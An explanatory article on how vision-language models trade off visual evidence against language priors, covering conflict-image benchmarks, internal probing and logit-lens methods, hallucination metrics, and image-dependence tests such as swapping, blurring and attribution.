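# How vision-language models weigh the image against language priors

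## What does it mean for a model to answer from its language prior instead of the image?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Each answer can draw on both the image and the language prior. The language prior is the answer the model expects from the text patterns and world knowledge it learned in training, whatever the image shows. Usually the two agree, and then you can't tell from the answer which of them produced it. For example, if a model is asked the colour of a yellow banana in a photograph, "yellow" could have come from either.

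Researchers therefore work with conflict images, which contradict the prior. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, use a blue banana as their example. The answer "blue" is an image win. The answer "yellow" is a prior win, and because the image shows something else, it also goes by the name of prior override. It is one form of hallucination, which means output text that the image does not support. (Object hallucination, the form that matters most in captions, is naming an object that is absent.)

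How often the prior overrides the image depends heavily on the model and the task. On 493 images of wrongly coloured things, the ten open models in that study favoured the image's colour in 58 to 96% of cases, but models do much worse at counting legs.

### Five-legged pumas and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) took subjects that every large model knows and changed one countable feature in each. Image generators added a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, while scripts drew the flags, boards and grids. People then removed the poor or debatable generated images. The resulting benchmark, VLMBias, has 464 pictures at three resolutions each, for a total of 1,392 images.

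The questions are deliberately plain ("How many legs does this animal have?"), so that only the picture and the model's own expectations can influence the answer. Several earlier benchmarks put a false or leading statement in the question itself, so a wrong answer might have come from the wording. The accuracies below are averages over five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

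| Domain | Alteration | Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed number of stripes, circles, points or curves | 207 | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or swapped | 144 | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26% |
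| Optical illusions | In half the images, a change that reverses the textbook answer | 396 | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% |

All five models scored 100% on a check with unaltered pictures. On VLMBias they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from common knowledge. Of the wrong answers about animals, 94.14% gave the normal number of legs, whereas random miscounting would have produced more varied errors.

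The headline score of 17.05% is, if anything, a little high, because it includes the illusions, which are yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. The average of the other six domains is 11.4%. The grids also differ in kind. The researchers invented them, so nobody has prior knowledge of them, and the bias there comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from anything the model learned about the world.

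A prompt to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the visible image raised average accuracy by only 1.87 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.52% to 60.81% when it was given two labelled examples and a hint that the number of legs was unusual, but a model with that hint could answer "five" for a puma without counting. Moondream-2B, a tiny open model trained to count, provides better evidence that the extra legs can be detected, since it scored 74.36% on the same animals.

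Newer models do better, but unevenly. GPT-5 reached 30.72% in the tests by Vo and colleagues, largely because it scored 84.72% on chess pieces; it scored 4.76% on animals. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.4, GPT-5.2 at 28.0, Gemini 3 Pro at 50.6 and the company's own Seed2.0 Pro at 77.4. A later table in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* lists GPT-5.4 at 42.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.5 and the April version of Seed2.0 Lite at 80.6. ByteDance Seed reports these figures for its own models and its rivals' without explaining how it scored the answers, so they may not be comparable with the seven-domain average above.

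Training can also raise a model's score on one part of a benchmark while leaving its habit of answering from the language prior mostly in place. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models initially scored 0% on the animal part of the VLMBias benchmark. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and quadrupeds with varying numbers of legs, they scored between 22% and 35% on that part. Their gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

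Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that models still answer from the prior. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 554 pairs of normal and altered images, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two closed models, scored highest on normal images (96.9%) but got 47.5% on altered ones. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that closed models gave the normal count in all 21 runs on a picture of a three-legged bird, and in 18 of 21 runs on a picture of a five-legged wolf, which GPT-6.1 Terra counted correctly. Two pictures are too few to estimate an accuracy rate. General vision has meanwhile improved. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 consistently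 solve many image problems that the best models of a year earlier could not.

### From pixels to an answer

Tracing how LLaVA-1.5-7B processes the blue banana helps show where a prior can affect the answer. The model is open and fairly simple, and researchers often study its internals.

The model first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. A vision encoder (here CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions) divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projector then maps each vector to 4,096 numbers to match the size of the language model's word vectors. The resulting 576 vectors, called image tokens, go into the input sequence before the question, and the language model processes them much as it processes words.

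The language model is a stack of 32 decoder layers. Every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Positions exchange information only through attention. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and each head computes, for a position $i$, how much to take from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ and turns the results into attention weights that sum to one:

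$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then mixes the value vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the residual stream at $i$. An attention weight therefore measures how much of the mixture comes from a position, but not what the value vector there contains or whether later layers use it.

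In this design, tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so the model processes the banana's patches in the same way through all 32 layers whether the question is about colour or price. For the model to answer "blue", attention heads at later positions have to retrieve the colour and carry it to the answer position, which is the last position of the prompt and the one from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The model can answer from its prior without retrieving the colour, because the word "banana" or a recognisably banana-shaped set of patches is enough to trigger the prior.

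At the answer position, the output head converts the final residual stream into one number per token of the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The quantity to watch on a conflict image is the margin, the logit of the image-supported answer minus the logit of the prior-supported one:

$$m = z_{\text{blue}} - z_{\text{yellow}}$$

A margin of 1 means "blue" is about 2.7 times as probable as "yellow"; a negative margin means the model favours the prior's answer. The margin uses only the first token of each answer, but answers can be longer, so Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) also scored the full answers in *Believing Is Seeing*. On eight of the nine models they measured, the sign of the margin almost perfectly predicted which full answer the model preferred.

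Other designs bring the image in differently. Llama 3.2 Vision keeps it out of the token sequence and reads it through separate cross-attention layers, Emu3 turns it into discrete tokens from the same vocabulary as words, and Fuyu passes image patches through a single linear layer instead of a vision encoder. Vankadaru and DuTell compare eleven open models across eight such architectures. Developers of frontier models do not release the weights, so outsiders can test only inputs and outputs. Nearly everything researchers know about how vision-language models work internally comes from open models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters.

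### Reading a half-finished answer

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, one can apply the output head early and see which words it favours. This is the logit lens. For the state $h^{(\ell)}$ at the answer position after layer $\ell$,

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

where Norm is the model's final normalisation step and $W$ is its output head. At the last layer this reproduces the model's actual prediction. At layer 15 it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. With the blue banana, one can plot the logits of "blue" and "yellow" layer by layer and look for the point where one overtakes the other. Even the spelling needs care: Nooralahzadeh and colleagues track six written forms of each answer and take the highest, where an earlier study had followed two.

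The lens can be misleading in early layers because training fits $W$ only to the states that come out of the last layer. Layer 5 may store "blue" in a different direction from the one the output head reads as "blue", since the layers in between can rotate and rescale their inputs. So if "blue" ranks low at layer 5, the colour may still be there in a form the head cannot read, and a word that ranks high may do so only because of an accidental alignment.

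A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to read out some property. It avoids part of this problem because it learns the layer's own format. In the ten models, probes could recover the image's colour about a tenth of the way through the network, whereas the lens showed the image's answer overtaking the prior's only after 36 to 71% of the layers. An early lens reading of "yellow" is therefore poor evidence that "blue" is absent from the model's internal states. But a probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, so to test use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by activation patching, which replaces internal states in one run with those from another.

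### Why the prior is there, and why it mostly helps

Developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which includes many facts about how things look. As Vo and colleagues point out, a model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 50 stars. Training on images then adds photographs in which chickens nearly always have two legs. The standard name for the resulting expectation is "language prior", but some of it may well come from pictures.

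What triggers a model's prior knowledge is easier to test than where that knowledge came from. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot", the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. In the VLMBias experiments, removing the background more than doubled average accuracy, from 17.05% to 38.14%, while printing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Recognising the subject therefore seems to be the trigger, and the picture alone can be enough. Alzahrani and colleagues' further conclusion that the knowledge itself must come from the vision side doesn't follow, because a picture of a parrot could just as well trigger a fact that the model learned from text.

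Consider what the habit costs on ordinary photographs. Almost every dog in a photograph has four legs, one or two of them often out of view behind the others or behind a sofa. A model that answers "four" whenever it recognises a dog will be right nearly every time, and more often than a model that counts only the legs it can make out. In the language of probability, the best guess combines the two sources:

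$$\log \frac{P(\text{five} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{four} \mid \text{image})} = \log \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{five})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{four})} + \log \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}$$

The last term is the prior, and for dogs it is very negative. An ideal observer would still say "five" if the picture were clear enough, because the first term on the right can grow without limit. People do roughly this, scoring 98.9% on normal images and 97.5% on altered ones in the *CounterCount* study. The models had the prior term about right but gave the image too little weight. On altered images, 77% of their errors were the normal count. They gave the normal count more often when a part had been removed (64 to 67% of cases) than when one had been added (22 to 36%).

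Training does little to correct a model's reliance on its language prior, because images that contradict the prior are rare in ordinary collections. They are more common among the cases people care about, such as an abnormal finding on a scan or an unexpected obstacle on a road.

### Three ways to say "yellow"

A wrong "yellow" reads the same whatever caused it, and there are at least three possible causes, with different remedies.

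A model may answer from its language prior because the visual evidence never reached it. Detail can be lost before the encoder runs. Vankadaru and DuTell found that on three models with small fixed input sizes, blurring or adding noise to the full-size photograph had almost no effect on whether the model followed the image, because scaling the picture down removed most of the damage. The same degradation had a large effect when they applied it at the model's input size. An extra leg a few pixels wide could vanish in the same way. The five-legged wolf in Zhang and colleagues may be an example, since an open model counted its legs correctly when given a finer view of the picture. In such cases, the remedy is higher resolution or a better encoder, and adjusting the language model won't help.

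A model may also encode the visual evidence but still answer from its prior. Vo and colleagues tested for this in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They trained simple classifiers on its internal states to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifiers reached 95.26% accuracy on the encoder's output, 91.24% after the projector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. The full model scored 49.71%, about chance, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

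This striking gap comes with caveats. The language model has only half a billion parameters. The classifiers read an average over many positions, so they do not show that the leg count reached the answer position. And because the five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, a classifier might have detected traces of the editing rather than the number of legs. A control using plain rectangles, four versus five, avoids the editing problem, and the classifiers did even better on it (99.42% on the encoder's output). But the full model scored only 65.52% on the rectangles, where it had no prior to fall back on, so some of its trouble was ordinary bad counting. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue from their ten models that when models get colour wrong, they have usually encoded the evidence but overridden it.

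The image itself may also be ambiguous. A banana in deep blue shade might be yellow, and a fifth leg might be a tail. In such cases it is sensible to answer from the prior, and the problem is the picture or the label that marks the answer wrong. Models rely more on the prior as images get less clear. In seven of the comparisons by Vankadaru and DuTell, the strongest blur cut the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak or strong. Researchers can check for ambiguity by showing the images to people first, as *CounterCount* did with 25 annotators per image. On VLMBias, people under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of its images are hard to read at a glance.

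These causes are not sharply separated. A trace of blue so faint that a classifier can barely detect it might determine the model's answer when the prior is weak but not when it is strong, and it seems arbitrary whether to call the failure under a strong prior poor encoding or override.

### Labels and scores for hallucinations

A conflict image comes with a known right answer and a predicted wrong one, but a caption has neither. If a model describes a street in six sentences, someone has to decide which of the objects it named are actually in the image.

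The common automatic method is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It uses photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators outlined every object they found from a list of 80 categories and also wrote captions. CHAIR picks out the object words in the model's caption, maps synonyms to categories ("puppy" to dog), and labels an object as hallucinated if neither the outlines nor the human captions include it. Two rates follow:

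$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model captions a photograph "a dog with a frisbee on the grass beside a bench", but the photograph has no bench. Grass is not among the 80 object categories that the method checks, so one of the three counted mentions is a hallucination, and the caption as a whole counts as hallucinated. The method is easy to run and repeat, but limited. It ignores objects outside the 80 categories, and it counts a real object as a hallucination if the annotators overlooked it. It also doesn't check colours or numbers, so a caption that calls the blue banana yellow passes because the image does contain a banana.

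Once words are labeled as hallucinated or correct, one can test an internal detector, a score computed from the model's attention, internal states or output probabilities to flag likely hallucinations. One of the two standard measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

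AUROC doesn't depend on how rare hallucinations are, so it can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a model names 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hallucinations, and a detector flags 80 of those 100 along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. It catches 80% of the hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 80 of its 170 flags are right, a precision of 47%. If half of the 1,000 objects had been hallucinations, the same two rates would have given a precision of 89%.

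AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, shows that difference. It averages the detector's precision across all levels of recall, the share of hallucinations it catches. Its chance level equals the hallucination rate, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the objects are hallucinations, but five times the chance level when one in ten is.

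## How can one measure whether an answer depended on the image?

An answer depended on the image if a different image would have led the model to a different answer. Hallucination scores count only errors, so they miss correct answers that the model gave without using the image. Anyone can test for dependence by changing the image, and this is one of the few tests available for closed models. Output probabilities, where available, also reveal shifts too small to change the answer. Researchers who have the weights can also compare internal states or trace an answer back to parts of the input.

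### Swapping, covering and removing the image

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran most of the outside tests on one set of 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most of the questions ask whether a finding such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart is present. They tested five open vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the image.

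A model could answer many of the questions correctly without the image. MedGemma-27B-text, which was given no X-rays, scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five vision-language models. On 452 questions from a collection in which every finding is present, always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text says "yes" to nearly everything, so it scored 91.8% on these questions and beat all the vision-language models that did use the image.

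To find out which models used the X-ray, the researchers replaced it with another patient's. In one swap the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it reversed. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second. The researchers also blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that changed.

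| System | Swap, same correct answer | Swap, opposite correct answer | Marked region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 40.0 (only 25 cases) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 |

LLaVA-Med-7B's answers were all "yes", so they did not depend on the image. Mistral's answers did change with the image, but about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed.

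The result of the swap test depends on both how much a model relies on the image and how well it reads it. When the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite correct answer, the first three models repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. The language prior may not explain all of these repeats, since the image-only classifier has no language prior and still repeated 40.5% of its correct answers because it misreads many X-rays.

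The effect of covering the marked region is even easier to misread. It changed only 6.3% of the correct answers from the classifier, which uses only the image, presumably because the rest of the X-ray contains enough related signs. So a small effect doesn't show that an answer came from text. A large effect is more informative if covering an equally large region elsewhere has less effect. For Qwen3-VL-32B, covering a matching region elsewhere in the chest changed 13.5% of the correct answers, only 4 percentage points fewer than covering the marked region.

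The effect of removing the image depends on what replaces it. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. With random noise or a photograph of a cat, it always said "no". Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of these questions without an image, and it usually responded to the cat with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". These are sensible reactions to strange inputs, but they mean there may be no single answer the model "would have given without the image". Using another patient's X-ray instead at least gives the model an ordinary input.

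Also, whatever replaces the image, an unchanged answer does not show whether the model used the original. If a model says "yellow" both with and without a photograph of a yellow banana, it may have ignored the photograph, or it may have read the colour correctly and would have guessed the same without it.

Input tests work on frontier models. Vankadaru and DuTell took images that contradict a language prior, cropped them to the object that contradicts it, and gave the crops to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models still gave the answer that matched the image in 83 to 91% of cases, compared with 30 to 51% for random crops of the same size.

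### How much of a benchmark score needs the picture?

General benchmarks have a milder version of the X-ray problem. POPE, a popular test for object hallucination, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted a random 75% of the image tokens and found that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of its accuracy on POPE. This is partly because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens hold traces of the deleted ones. Blacking out 75% of the photograph itself reduced accuracy more, from 94–98% to 76–81% across seven open models. With no image, accuracy was 50–57%, close to guessing.

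On another benchmark, A-OKVQA, the seven models scored 38 to 51% without the image. Lan and colleagues also describe these scores as near chance, but that seems to overstate how much the benchmark requires the image, because guessing among the four options in its standard multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

Next, the researchers blacked out only the object in the question. On POPE photographs that had contained the object, the models still said it was there in 67 to 94% of cases. This doesn't show that they ignored the image, because the black patch kept the object's shape, and a patch shaped like a baseball glove is decent evidence that a glove was there. Covering the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its outline, lowered the figure to between 44 and 84%. The result that is hardest to explain away comes from images in which an image generator had replaced the object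 with something unrelated. Six models still said "yes" in 27 to 63% of those cases, although the correct answer was "no".

A gentler way to remove evidence is to blur the picture step by step. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did this on twelve benchmarks with three open models, using seven levels of blur, the last of which makes even the outlines of objects unrecognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. This excludes answers that changed and later happened to return. On average, 32.2% of answers survived the whole sequence in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. Asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B said "hay" throughout. As the blur increased, its explanation drifted from what the picture showed to what cows generally eat. (The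 benchmark's answer was grains.)

On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, strong blur cut overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks give a lot of credit for answers that are insensitive to visual detail.

There is a less worrying explanation for the RePOPE results. About half of POPE's questions ask about absent objects. A model that says "no" whenever it can't find the object will keep all its correct "no" answers however blurred the picture gets, and that alone would produce roughly the observed numbers. Such a model may well have searched the sharp photograph properly. The researchers calculated that a guesser would match a yes-or-no answer at all seven levels only once in 128 tries, but this assumes a fresh guess each time, so it doesn't rule out a model with a fixed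 default.

### The margin and the text-only prior

An answer either changes or doesn't, but the margin between the image's answer and the prior's can register a partial effect. The same comparison with no image measures the strength of the prior, and Vankadaru and DuTell count it in favour of the prior's answer:

$$\pi = z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{blue}} \quad \text{(question only)}$$

The image has then moved the margin by $m + \pi$. Suppose that $\pi = 3$ for the blue banana and that the margin with the image is 1. The image has moved the margin by 4 logits, and the answer follows the image. If $\pi = 6$ and the margin with the image is −1, the image has moved the margin by 5 logits, but the answer follows the prior. So when an answer follows the prior, the model may still have used the image, perhaps more than in a case where the answer followed the image.

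The text-only run also shows whether the image conflicts with a given model's prior. Vankadaru and DuTell keep an item only if the model favors the prior's answer without the image, which leaves 391 to 425 of the 500 items in their main set, depending on the model. As a further check on three LLaVA models, they replaced each picture with a blank grey one, and nearly all the cases where the model had favored the image's answer disappeared.

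The margin requires two answers chosen in advance. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compares the model's whole distribution over the next token instead. Software finds the region that the question is about and blurs it, and the sensitivity index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_y p(y \mid \text{image}, q)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{image}, q)}{p(y \mid \text{blurred image}, q)}$$

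Here $q$ is the question and $y$ runs over the vocabulary. Zhang treats a question as insensitive if the value is below 0.05. The share of insensitive questions ranged from 40 to 97% across six open models and three benchmarks. The same questions tended to be insensitive in different models (the average rank correlation was 0.40), so the cause lies partly in the questions. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, blurring the whole picture instead of only the region lowered the share from about 42% to 6%.

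When a model is confident, the index can stay below the threshold even though the logit margin between "yes" and "no" changes substantially. Suppose that blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 95% and raises "no" from 1% to 5%. The index is then about 0.025, which counts as insensitive, yet the margin has fallen by 1.65 logits.

Low sensitivity also doesn't reliably predict error. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 10.5% on the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and zero on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions, the order reversed, with error rates of 15% on the least sensitive fifth and 25% on the most sensitive, perhaps because questions that require close inspection of the image are harder.

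### Pictures that disagree with the prior

Much of the internal research relies on a few conflict sets, and they differ in what they treat as the prior.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built WHOOPS-AHA from 500 pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence ("The wolf is howling at the"), along with words that common sense would suggest and words that fit the picture. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "sun" got 26% and "moon" 17%, which counts as a win for the image even though neither probability was high. The scoring slightly favours the image because it compares the common-sense word that was most likely without the picture with the picture-based word that was most likely with it.

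ViLP, which Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, introduced, has 300 questions with three generated images each. One image matches the expected answer $a_{\text{prior}}$ and the other two call for unlikely answers $a_{\text{test}}$. The design requires the image to reverse the odds:

$$P(a_{\text{prior}} \mid q) \text{ high},\quad P(a_{\text{test}} \mid q) \text{ low};\qquad P(a_{\text{prior}} \mid q, \text{image}) \text{ low},\quad P(a_{\text{test}} \mid q, \text{image}) \text{ high}$$

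The designers used human expectations to judge these probabilities. People scored about 98% on the finished ViLP set, and GPT-4o scored 66.17%. Each question opens with a fact that points to the expected answer. For example, the model reads that a football is a sphere and then sees one shaped like a ring. A wrong answer may therefore come from the prompt's text as much as from what the model learned in training.

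The Visual CounterFact dataset, from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), changes one attribute of a familiar object at a time. It contains 575 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, recoloured without altering their texture or shading, and another 877 that reverse a familiar size relation, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry. The set is useful because it comes with two questions, "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" On the first, three open models scored above 80% even when the picture contradicted the prior. On the second, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 84.17% with a normal picture to 37.91% with a recoloured one. In the size task, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 96.64% to 23.15%. These wrong answers depended heavily on the image, since they matched the picture even though the question called for general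 knowledge.

NaturalBench tests this with real photographs, without impossible objects. As Vankadaru and DuTell describe it, each yes-or-no question comes with two photographs that have opposite answers. A model's answer without an image is right for one photograph and wrong for the other, so a model that ignores the image can't score above 50%. Three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted their text-only answer. But that answer mostly reflected a tendency to say "yes" or "no", so the results may not carry over to knowledge about bananas or pumas.

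### Comparing internal states with and without the image

With the weights available, one can look for the image's effect before the model produces an answer. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, run each question twice, once with the image and once without. In both runs they record the residual stream at the answer position after every layer. This sequence of states is the "chain of embedding". At each layer $\ell$ they compute the cosine distance between the two runs:

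$$d_\ell = 1 - \cos\left(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{image}},\ h^{(\ell)}_{\text{no image}}\right)$$

They then divide the questions by whether the model's answer changes when they remove the image. In the early layers, the average distance is about the same for both groups. From some layer onwards, it is clearly larger for the questions whose answers change. Long and colleagues call this layer the visual integration point, $\ell^*$. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, it falls around layers 18 to 20, and its position varies little between datasets. They found such a point in all ten open models they tested, on each of six datasets.

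The total visual integration score for a single question is the average distance from that layer to the last layer, $L$:

$$\text{TVI} = \frac{1}{L - \ell^* + 1} \sum_{\ell=\ell^*}^{L} d_\ell$$

A low score is meant to indicate a strong language prior. On VLind-Bench, whose questions require the image, the score's rank correlation with correct answers was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The correlation was 0.15 for the same average over the earlier layers, 0.09 for the amount of attention to the image, and 0.30 for the difference between the outputs with and without the image. The score's advantage over comparing outputs can be much smaller. For InternVL3-8B on ViLP, the correlation was 0.571 for the score and 0.562 for the output comparison, a difference that hardly justifies the extra access the score requires.

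The integration point is somewhat circular. The researchers sort questions by whether the final answer changes, and the last layers produce that answer, so the two groups must separate at some layer. Which layer that is would be informative, but the researchers picked it by hand for the main analysis. Removing the image also deletes hundreds of tokens from the input, and some of the distance may reflect this rather than the image's content.

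A large distance also doesn't show whether the state moved towards the right answer. When Long and colleagues applied a method that increases attention to the image, the average score almost quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, while accuracy rose only from 50.00% to 52.33%. They take this as support for the score, but it also shows that the internal state can move a lot while the answers improve very little.

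### Tracing the answer back to the input

Attribution methods try to divide the responsibility for one output among the parts of the input. Raw attention weights are the simplest candidate, but a weight in a late layer points to a position whose vector has already absorbed information from other positions. Relevancy maps, which Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2021, try to account for this. For each attention head, one multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, meaning how much the logit of the chosen word would rise if the weight rose slightly. One then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for each layer. A relevancy matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so that each position is relevant only to itself, and accumulates the contributions layer by layer:

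$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R$$

The row of $R$ for the position that predicts the word then gives a relevancy $R_i$ for each input position $i$. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, turn this into a share for the image:

$$\text{relative image relevancy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}$$

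One experiment had InstructBLIP describe the pictures in AMBER, a benchmark that lists which objects are present and which ones models are likely to make up. The image's share was significantly lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones. But the share also fell as the description got longer, and hallucinated objects tended to appear late, so position alone may explain part of the difference.

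They also gave the model a completely black picture, and fewer than 10% of the image tokens collected more than half of the relevancy that fell on the image. A high score for an image token therefore doesn't show that the token gave the model any information about the picture. Because the method discards negative products, it also can't show evidence against the chosen word.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit differently and need no gradients. One treats the image and the question as two players and lets $v$ be the margin when only some of them are present. The image's value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the players could arrive:

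$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{question})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{neither})\big]$$

Suppose the margin for the blue banana is 2 with both inputs, −3 with the question alone, and 0 in the other two cases. The image then gets 2.5 and the question −0.5, which add up to 2. To report shares, one can divide each absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives the image 83%. These shares don't show the size of the effect, since a margin a hundred times smaller could give the same 83%. The method also relies on how the model behaves when it gets an image and no question, which is at least as odd an input as a question with no image. One can give every word and image patch its own value in the same way, but the number of combinations doubles with each addition, so in practice one has to estimate the values from a sample of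 combinations.

Different attribution methods can point to different parts of the same picture. On 20 WHOOPS-AHA pictures, Ortu and colleagues compared the object that contradicts common sense with the background. In Gemma-3-12B, a set of attention heads that favour the image's answer gave the object a median of 4.41 times as much attention as the background. A simple gradient method gave the object 1.74 times as much weight as the background, and randomly chosen heads gave it 0.92 times as much attention. To test which method better identified the parts of the image that affected the answer, they deleted image patches in LLaVA-NeXT. Deleting the 10 to 30% of patches that received the most attention from the heads selected in that model caused a sharp increase in common-sense answers. Deleting the patches with the largest gradients had a weaker effect, and deleting random patches had very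 little.

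## Does a model stop using the image as its answer gets longer?

Swapping or blurring the image tests whether an answer as a whole depended on it. But in a caption or chain of reasoning hundreds of words long, the early words may depend on the image far more than the late ones. *CRoPS* (2026) compares the model's next-token distributions with and without the image tokens at each step of an answer. The difference between them shrinks sharply as the answer grows.

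One explanation is that the image loses influence as the model's own text accumulates, so later words follow the language prior. The other is that the model has already copied the information it needs from the image. Once a caption contains "a brown dog on a beach", those words carry information from the photograph, and the model's internal states at their positions may carry more. Similarly, someone who has written down the side lengths of a triangle can finish a calculation without looking at the diagram again. The first would be a fault, but the second needn't be if the copied information is correct.

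### The decline in captions and in reasoning

Most of the evidence concerns the visual attention share, the fraction of a generated token's attention weight that falls on image tokens. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, tracked it in eight open models while these captioned 500 COCO photographs. For the token at step $t$, they averaged over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{tj}$$

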